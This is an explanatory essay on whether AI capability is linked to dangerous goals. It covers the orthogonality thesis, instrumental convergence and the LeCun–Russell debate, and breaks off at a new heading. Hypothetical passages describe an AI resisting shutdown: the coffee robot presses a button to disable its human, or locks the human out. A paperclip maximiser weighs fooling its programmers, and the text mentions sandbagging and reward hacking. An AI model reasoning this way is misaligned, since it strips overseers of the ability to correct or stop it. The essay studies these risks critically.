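# The relation between AI capability and dangerous goals

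## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI safety researchers and philosophers ask whether an AI system's ability to do difficult things has any connection with a tendency to pursue goals that would harm people. Philosophers first discussed this question for hypothetical machines far more intelligent than any human. Now that companies run AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, researchers also study it experimentally.

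The answer affects how much danger to expect from stronger AI. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, AI systems would escape human control only if they had abilities strong enough to undermine that control, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Developers are deliberately increasing the abilities. If the tendency is unrelated to ability, that work doesn't change it. If greater ability brings harmful tendencies with it, the first two conditions become more likely together, and anyone who estimates the probability of each separately and multiplies them will underestimate the risk. If greater ability improves a system's goals, progress offsets some of the danger it creates. Experts disagree about all three conditions,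 and Bengio and colleagues attribute the wide range of opinion on the overall risk to those disagreements.

AI companies already have to take a position on this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes separate claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) about ability (its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities) and goals (severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely). The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's case in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason won't hold for long, and how long it holds depends on what happens to models'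 goals as their abilities grow.

### Intelligence, capability and tendency

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given result. The definition doesn't include wisdom, kindness or good taste in results, so an agent that plans brilliantly towards a pointless end counts as intelligent. Müller and Cannon, whose position Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review in *Artificial Intelligence*, use a richer sense of general intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. Including good judgement about ends in the definition largely settles in advance whether intelligent systems have good ends. The narrow sense is preferable because it leaves that question open.

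Capability means what a system can do when it tries, and experimenters mostly measure it by success on tasks. Bengio and colleagues add that capabilities hold "in specific conditions". For example, the same model can do more with a web browser than without one. The words "when it tries" matter because a system may score below its real ability on a test, perhaps to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring. Researchers call this sandbagging. Worries about dangerous AI do not require a single quantity called general intelligence, because, as Bales and colleagues point out, it is enough for a system to be very good at the various tasks that help in gaining power.

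A tendency, usually called a "propensity" in the technical literature, is what a system is inclined to do when several courses are open to it. A bookkeeper may have the capability to falsify the firm's accounts undetected but a tendency to keep them honest, shown over years with plenty of chances to do otherwise. Both matter to an employer, in different ways, and the same is true for AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI models, grants that a capability for harm is a risk even without the tendency, but calls it a risk "of a different order" because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This leaves open who would be giving the instructions.

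There is a mathematical version of the contrast, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) set out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from a standard model in educational testing. Write θ for a system's ability and b for the difficulty of a task. The chance of success is then

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The number a sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability never lowers it.

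Tendencies behave differently, because a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the long shot, a timid one takes the certain ten dollars, and both miss the best bet. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, let θ stand for the strength of the tendency, and multiply two curves:

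P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The factor A scales the peak to 1. Success is high between the limits and falls on either side. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the ordinary formula for ability.

One practical consequence is that a bad result does not show whether a system lacked the ability or had a tendency that got in the way. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but has a bias about age or gender. The system could find the best assignment, but its bias regularly leads it to choose another, so a test that records only failure would underrate its ability. The paper also reports experiments that pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of several such scales, including risk aversion. Capabilities and tendencies together predicted the models' success better than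 either did alone.

The measurement of tendencies is still new, however. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test questions for 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power. One language model wrote the questions, each meant to correspond to a range on a seven-step scale of the tendency. Another model then rated the questions without seeing the intended ranges. Its ratings matched both ends of the range exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 questions, and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. That is tolerable for a first instrument, but far less precise than the scores people quote for coding benchmarks.

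Even specialists conflate the two notions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes its list of eight warning signs as "capability-focused". Persuasion and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to new machines) fit that label, but self-preservation and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) at least partly concern what a system is inclined to do. An experiment showing that a model can copy itself is evidence about a different condition for disaster than one showing that it resists shutdown without being instructed to.

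### Goals and misalignment

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom's everyday example of an instrumental goal is filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to do it, but people do it because the trouble that follows if they don't would interfere with nearly everything else they want. For most parents, spending an evening with their children is a final goal.

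The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. One politician may want power for its own sake, while another wants it to build a railway. The two may behave alike for years, so it is hard to infer final goals from behaviour. Similarly, a system that seeks power could have it as either a final or an instrumental goal.

Saying that an AI system has goals need not imply that it has feelings. The usual argument about power-seeking depends on the system behaving in ways that steer towards some outcomes and away from others. Bales and colleagues note that the argument does not assume that AI systems are conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires.

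An AI system is misaligned if it has goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would not want. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent navigated as well as before but pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and going to the old spot.

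The coin agent also shows that a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, since it put nobody at risk. If a criminal builds a system to empty bank accounts and it does so faithfully, it is aligned with its developer but dangerous to everyone else. This is why Bengio and colleagues say that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Misalignment also does not always mean that people have lost control. Uuk and colleagues observe that sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control.

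### Three meanings of "independent"

The claim that intelligence and goals are independent can mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that every combination of capability and goal could exist. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a version of this claim. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows for small exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal in memory. He also says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a very intelligent system the goal one would like. *Orthogonality thesis*, an explanatory article, is blunter. It says that a machine devoted to making paperclips and a kindly one could both be designed, and that the thesis is not about which of them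 anybody would want to build.

Statistical independence is a stronger claim, and it concerns the systems that actually exist or will exist. It means that knowing how capable a system is doesn't help you predict its goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can be confused with this claim because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal".

Causal independence is a claim about change: take a system, make it more capable, and its goals stay as they were.

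Possibility does not imply statistical independence. In a simple numerical example, 50 of 100 agents are highly capable and 50 are weak.

| | Dangerous goals | Harmless goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Weak | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

All four combinations occur, so the claim about possibility is true of this population. But a capable agent picked at random has a four in five chance of being dangerous, compared with one in five for a weak agent. The usual measure of correlation for such a table runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. Its value here is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6, which is strong by most standards. The ten capable and harmless agents prove that capability does not guarantee danger, but the chance that a randomly picked capable agent is dangerous is still four in five.

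The table also doesn't show what causes the correlation. Suppose the agents come from two workshops. A careless one made 50 agents, 40 of them capable, and all 50 turned out dangerous. A careful one made the other 50, only 10 of them capable, and all 50 turned out harmless. Combining the two groups gives the same table, with the same correlation of 0.6, although capability had no effect on any agent's goals. The careful workshop could therefore make its 40 weak agents capable without making them dangerous.

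Suppose instead that there is one workshop, and that the 50 capable agents began with the same mix of goals as the weak ones, with 10 dangerous and 40 harmless. Upgrading them made 30 of the harmless ones dangerous. The table is again identical, but now upgrading a harmless agent has a three in four chance of making it dangerous.

A correlation of zero would not settle the causal question either. Greater capability might make agents more likely to develop dangerous goals while developers, knowing this, put more effort into correcting the more capable agents, so that the two effects cancel. The danger would then appear when developers reduced that effort. This problem makes it hard to learn about the effect of capability by comparing a company's successive models, since the company typically changes the training and safeguards along with the capability.

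### Four views

Four views on the question recur in the literature. Some hold that almost any goal can accompany any level of intelligence, and warn that a highly intelligent system may therefore have terrible goals. Others hold that because intelligence does not dictate goals, a highly intelligent system need not have dangerous ones, such as gaining power. A third group thinks greater intelligence tends to improve an agent's goals. A fourth thinks most final goals, including harmless ones, give a capable agent reasons to seek power, which is the core of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

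The warning and the reassurance both rest on the premise that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, but they reach opposite conclusions. As a claim about possibility, the premise does not settle which is right, just as knowing that all four boxes of the table contain somebody does not tell you how many people are in each. The view that intelligence improves goals, by contrast, implies that the two are not causally independent. The view about power is compatible with the warning, and Bostrom holds both. He thinks final goals can vary freely but expects instrumental goals to converge.

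## The view that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal

Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis to stop readers from picturing AI systems as people. He imagines a space that contains every possible mind. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, are close together in that space because their brains are nearly identical, however different the two seem. An artificial mind could be far from both. Even an alien would have evolved, so we could guess that it cares about food, injury or its offspring, but a machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom suggests that its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

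Nick Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with these axes, nearly every point would represent an agent that could exist. The graph is only a rough picture, since goals have no natural order from low to high.

The idea has a precedent in the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Hume thought this was true even of beliefs about what is good. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of common assumptions about general AI, links Bostrom's notion of intelligence to Hume's claim that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

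Bostrom uses Hume's theory against the objection that a very intelligent machine would learn a great deal, and that some of what it learned, perhaps that cruelty is wrong, might change what it wants. If Hume was right, a new belief could do that only if the machine already had a relevant desire.

Hume also complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The article *Orthogonality thesis* needs only a modest part of this idea, namely that people can identify purely factual questions, such as "How many paperclips would this plan produce?", and answer them without settling any question of value.

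### Swapping the goal

The main argument for the thesis looks at what a planner does. Let a be an action, o a possible outcome, and U a function that gives each outcome a score. An expected utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always takes the action with the best average score, chooses the a that maximises

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) · U(o).

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The planner lists its available actions and predicts the possible outcomes of each, with their probabilities. It uses U only in the next step, to score the outcomes. It then averages each action's scores, weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average.

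Suppose the planner can afford one new building. A wire factory has a 90% chance of opening and would then make a million paperclips, so the planner expects 900,000 on average. It works out the other figures in the same way. (The computing centre cures a few patients because doctors would use it to read scans.)

| Building | Paperclips made | Digits of pi calculated | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|---|
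| Wire factory | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing centre | 0 | 800 million | 40 |
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The planner builds the factory if U counts paperclips, the computing centre if U counts digits of pi, and the hospital if U measures human welfare by patients cured. Changing U changes which forecast results matter, but not the forecasts themselves or the rule for choosing. A real planner wouldn't forecast results it had no use for, but it could. Greater intelligence would give it more accurate forecasts and more buildings to consider, which would help it under any of the three functions.

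The same point can be made without mathematics. *Orthogonality thesis* imagines aliens offering a million dollars for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would still remember to eat, and they would fund research into better machines, because both lead to more paperclips. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a parent who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. The parent keeps doing so even after noticing that cubes are boring. It argues that for any mind that can work out how to make cubes for pay, there could be another that does the same calculations and acts on them directly, without needing to be paid.

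*Orthogonality thesis* also defends the stronger claim that such an agent would need no special complication or defect, and that the only difficulty it would face is that of achieving the goal itself. Some goals are impossible. For example, no one could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid.

An intelligent agent might ask whether paperclips are worth making. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the agent would need some standard for comparing goals, and that the standard it has is its present goal, U. When it considers replacing U with another function V, it compares E[U | keep U] with E[U | adopt V]. Both are expected numbers of paperclips, and an agent that stops caring about paperclips will usually make fewer of them.

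The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that, say, preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer is correct by definition, so it leaves open whether the AI systems people actually build will resemble the pure maximiser or the agent that would switch to a worthier aim.

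Some agent designs have no place to insert an arbitrary goal function. *Orthogonality thesis* gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about what arrives through its sensors, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about the number of diamonds in the world. This does not refute the thesis, which requires only that some design could pursue the goal.

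Reinforcement learning offers a closer test of this view. In this training method, a program gives the system numerical rewards, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that developers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward, provided the rewards are not too rare. Some systems have become superhuman at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles, without playing the game as its designers intended. Dung holds that the reward function serves as the final goal, so changing the reward is a practical way of swapping one final goal for another.

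The parallel is imperfect because choosing a reward isn't the same as choosing a goal. The agent in the coin game described earlier did not learn to seek what its designers intended. Dung also leaves open whether just any reward could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, that ability would limit which goals an AI could have.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a broader objection, that decision theory simply assumes knowledge and values are separate. Probability (P) and utility (U) are different symbols in the formula because somebody wrote it that way. In living things, knowledge and values develop together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That is a good reason to doubt that minds produced by evolution, or by something like it, will have goals unrelated to their abilities, but it doesn't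 show that a mind with separate knowledge and values is impossible.

### If Hume was wrong

Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, and Bostrom avoids relying on it. He sees three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, so that anyone who really understood that torture is wrong would feel some reluctance to torture.

Even if beliefs can motivate an agent, its standing desires could be strong enough to override them, much as a craving for cigarettes can defeat a smoker's belief that he ought to stop. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), expects committed moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, to reject this. They would say moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override desires.

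An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate by themselves. Danaher compares this with an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga that natural selection favours whatever helps genes to survive, and a false belief may do that as well as a true one. Similarly, a planner may be able to achieve its goals without having true beliefs about everything. Danaher says developers would presumably push their systems towards the truth, but Bostrom's argument requires only that intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs on this one subject. This is in principle Bostrom's best reply, but it is weaker for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including moral argument. If beliefs that motivate by themselves exist, those systems have had ample opportunity to learn them.

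Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Danaher finds such a system hard to imagine, partly because it's unclear what would count as working like a belief.

This view concerns intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers hold that certain desires are irrational in themselves. His example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his future pains and pleasures like anyone else, except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. He has no false belief about how the agony will feel, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anybody would.

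Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks the reader to grant only that the man could be intelligent. He might plan superbly despite his strange concerns. On Monday, for instance, he might foresee that he will try to cancel Tuesday's painful appointment when the day arrives, and pay a deposit large enough to stop himself. A function U that gives future Tuesdays zero weight would describe his concerns.

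Bostrom treats objective morality the same way. He says that even if a fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, a brilliant planner might lack whatever other ability that requires.

### Armstrong's argument

An AI design with a separate utility function can easily be given a different goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), accepts that the thesis is trivially true of such designs and tries to support it for other designs, including neural networks. He defends a restricted version: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues first for idealised agents, then for human-level AI systems that people could build, and finally for superhuman systems that people or those AIs could build.

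AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that earns rewards at least as well as any other, up to a constant, whatever the rewards are for. No computer could run AIXI, and even its computable versions would need absurd amounts of computing power. To extend the argument to physically possible agents, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like designer to design a machine that will achieve some goal G in the real world. If the designer can succeed, the machine is possible, even though the designer isn't. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some G even a designer with unlimited intelligence would fail, as would a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years to work on the problem.

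This doesn't quite prove the thesis, because it assumes that the designer would succeed. But it does make the thesis difficult to deny, since it is hard to see why such a designer would fail just because the goal involved paperclips.

Armstrong then argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could give it the goals of any human being who has ever lived, from religious saints to serial killers. To go further, he uses the example of a man with a gun to his head, who will fill in forms or press buttons in a peculiar order without becoming any less intelligent. One program could contain counterparts of both the gunman and the captive. A simple routine would measure progress towards the assigned goal and, whenever progress stopped, punish the rest of the system, which would care above all about its own survival. The whole system would then pursue anything the routine could measure.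 If the rest of the system were capable, it would probably look for ways to fool the measurement, so the example is better evidence that such systems are possible than of how to build one.

For superhuman systems, Armstrong argues mainly against what he calls convergence, the claim that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. People or AIs who build a superintelligence to pursue a goal outside that set have an obvious reason to prevent it from drifting away from that goal. Convergence implies that they would all fail, even those who foresaw the drift and tried to stop it. Armstrong concedes that his case is weaker against the milder claim that superintelligences could not have some large categories of goals.

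He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best serves G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. This repeats the swap, with the oracle supplying P and the human-level AI supplying U. It works if the oracle only answers questions. An oracle with its own goals could slant its answers to serve them, and the combined system might then serve the oracle's goals instead of G.

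### Exceptions, and an agent that gains by changing its goal

Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Bostrom adds that storing a set of goals may not be enough for an agent to have them, because they must also shape its decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that badly wants to be stupid may start out intelligent, but it won't stay that way for long, and Armstrong thinks it's hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent in the first place.

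*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a case that could matter more than these curiosities. An agent with goal U normally keeps it because adopting another goal V would serve U less well, so E[U | keep U] is larger than E[U | adopt V]. The second can be larger when other agents can see the agent's goal, at least in part, and treat the agent differently because of it.

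In an example from Häggström's later paper, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the captor's goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser calculates that agreeing would produce more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Pretending to agree would not help, because the captor can read its actual goal.

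Ordinary bargaining could have the same effect. Suppose an agent promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Alice expects that the agent will have no reason to give her the reward once she has helped, so she doesn't help. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that it strongly prefers to keep its promises, Alice can trust it, and both do better. In a negotiation over $100, an agent will probably get $80 if the other side can see that the agent would hate to accept less, but two such agents negotiating with each other would get nothing.

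Because a more intelligent agent should understand these opportunities better, Miller and colleagues conclude that its goals would partly depend on its intelligence. They therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in every environment. In the weak version, for more or less any pairing there is some environment in which it is possible. (*Orthogonality thesis* uses "strong" for a different claim, that a strange goal brings no extra difficulty.) The self-modifying agent is a counterexample to the strong version only, because an agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to please anyone and can keep whatever goal it has.

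At the other extreme, agents compete so fiercely that falling slightly behind means destruction. If they all have the same technology and can't agree to limit the competition, agents that give more weight to winning allies and resources gain an edge over the rest. The survivors might end up with nearly identical goals that keep only a trace of what they originally wanted.

The changes move an agent's goals towards whatever brings better treatment from others, which need not make the agent kinder. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximiser gives weight to its programmers' wishes, and later to the welfare of humanity, because they could switch it off. It would have preferred to keep its goal and fool them, but it judged the chance of getting caught too high. A draft from January 2020, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describes a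 paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting both goals equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. Giving in is the better choice by their new, mixed standard, so the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips after agreeing to every step.

The published version added "Strong" before "Orthogonality Thesis" in the title, and a sentence saying that nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of general AI. Both changes were right. The paper shows that some combinations of goal and intelligence would be unstable in some settings, which counts against reading "freely vary" to mean that goals never respond to intelligence. But it gives no reason to think that the goals an agent moved to would be safe.

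### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis defeats the common reassurance that a superintelligence would surely be too wise to turn people into paperclips. That reassurance is a claim about every possible superintelligence, so one possible exception is enough to refute it, and the arguments above make an exception very plausible. But they don't show how likely a given system is to have bad goals. *Orthogonality* says explicitly that any method of producing AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and it treats the question of which ones as separate.

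Supporters sometimes mix the thesis with predictions about which goals are easier to build into an AI. Just before he states the thesis, Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The thesis does not support this prediction. The prediction also looks doubtful for language models, because their training starts from human writing rather than from a utility function specified by a programmer.

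Armstrong's wording shifts in a similar way. He first claims that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal "can exist". For agents that people could build, he falls back on what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals an agent could have. Read strictly, this is still a claim about possibility, that intelligence rules out very few goals. But readers could naturally take it to mean that you can infer almost nothing about an agent's likely goals from its intelligence, which is a much stronger claim that he doesn't argue for.

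Every combination of capability and goals can occur even when capability is a good clue to goals, as in the earlier table of 100 agents. Armstrong's arguments could all be sound if 99 of 100 superintelligent systems were kind and one wanted only paperclips, or if the reverse were true.

Armstrong's opening evidence has the same weakness. He lists scientists of very different character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski, and takes them as a hint that high intelligence doesn't strongly affect ethics. Chosen examples can show that brilliant people of every kind exist, but to show that intelligence makes little difference, he would need to compare how common each kind is among brilliant people and among everyone else.

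His conclusion, that nobody can "rely on" an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent, is reasonable if relying means treating it as certain. But intelligence could still be some evidence that an agent is moral. Armstrong is more careful when discussing what the thesis means for AI designers. He says that real teams will use particular methods to aim at a narrow range of goals, and that the thesis serves them mainly as a warning not to expect good goals without working to produce them.

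Turning that warning into an estimate of risk requires premises about how systems come to have their goals. Dung writes that the danger would be significant if superintelligence will probably exist and giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and calls both strong assumptions. The online essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour gaining intelligence and keeping options open will tend to win. If so, intelligence and goals would be correlated even though almost every combination remained possible. The essay offers no guarantee that the winning goals would be compatible with human ones.

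## The view that capable machines need not want anything dangerous

If intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants, a machine could become very intelligent without ever wanting power. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) finds this reassuring. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else.

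On this account, people expect clever machines to be domineering because humans, the clever species they know best, are domineering. Humans got both traits from natural selection, which is a competition. Pinker says in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, that reasoning in human brains comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. Engineers could leave those goals out of a machine. It might then think like the shmoos, blobs in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

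Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in "Don't Fear the Terminator," a 2019 article in *Scientific American*. They compare intelligence to horns. Both are adaptations that an animal can use to survive or to dominate others, but neither creates the urge to dominate. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

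LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain why only the males fight.

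But the comparison is not evidence about the drive to survive, since elephants of both sexes try to stay alive. Pinker also likes to point out that women are highly intelligent without being conquerors. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who broadly shares Pinker's view, concedes in a footnote to an essay for Human Progress that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others tamper with their goals.

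The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, also faults the logic of the essay's subtitle. Evolution may produce a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean anything that didn't evolve will lack one. LeCun and Zador can still reply that anyone who expects self-preservation in machines should say where it would come from. It has at least two possible sources, since a machine might protect itself because it has a job to finish or because it learned the habit from human writing.

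### The coffee robot

LeCun's Facebook post about the essay on 26 September 2019 started an argument about the first of these. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that people who worry about AI seeking power aren't assuming an urge to dominate. Olds argued that a system with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown simply because shutdown would stop it from making money.

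Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and p is the chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. The robot scores 1 − p on average if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

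Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond. LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- They would also be incompetent not to provide a way of adding new safeguards later.
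- Any machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine designed only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The safeguards work in Russell's example, but only against actions the designers thought to penalise. Suppose they subtract a penalty c for pressing the button. Pressing now scores 1 − c, so the robot presses it only if c is smaller than p. A penalty larger than the value of the coffee always prevents this. But if the robot can also lock the human out of the kitchen, and nobody penalised that, locking the door scores 1 and the robot does that instead. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

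Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best plan. He argued that a robot that wasn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect humans, while an all-powerful one could survive in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the example as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador has a point about violence, since attacks are risky in any realistic setting, but his force field would remove the control that Russell wanted to keep.

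Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, giving the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a bad side effect and correcting it. Both descriptions are fair, but Facebook could make the correction partly because the ranking system had no way to prevent it.

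LeCun expected machines to be much easier to control than people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education influence people only from outside. Bengio agreed that this was an advantage but worried that future systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to control them. LeCun suggested using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. Bengio answered that AI systems trained as judges tend to be biased, and that the problem needed much more research.

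By the end of the exchange, LeCun thought the participants perhaps agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio replied that as agents become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react. Bengio had earlier suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

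LeCun's case now rested on what competent designers would do, and very little on the nature of intelligence. TurnTrout thinks few people changed their minds. He writes that the participants should have debated how likely it is, given the objectives an AI might really have, that seeking power is the best strategy or that training produces it. He has since warned against treating an AI's reward as its goal, and the coin agent shows why. This weakens both arguments, because Russell can't infer what a trained robot will do from what would maximise its reward, and LeCun can't assume that the robot will come to care about a safeguard in its objective.

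### Can designers be relied on?

Pinker thinks AI developers will build in safeguards with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. He also calls the stories about paperclip machines self-refuting. They require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. In the Popular Science extract, he says that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence.

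The point about testing is reasonable, but the point about understanding fits badly with Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A very intelligent machine would probably understand that its makers didn't want to become paperclips, but if goals are separate from intelligence, understanding a wish doesn't make the machine care about it. Pinker could reply that nobody would want to use a machine that ignored its users' intentions. That may well be true, but it's a claim about what people will build and buy.

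His confidence also depended on slow progress. In 2015 he expected plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". There is now less time for feedback, and humans do less of the development work. As of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase, according to *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026).

### Systems that wait to be asked

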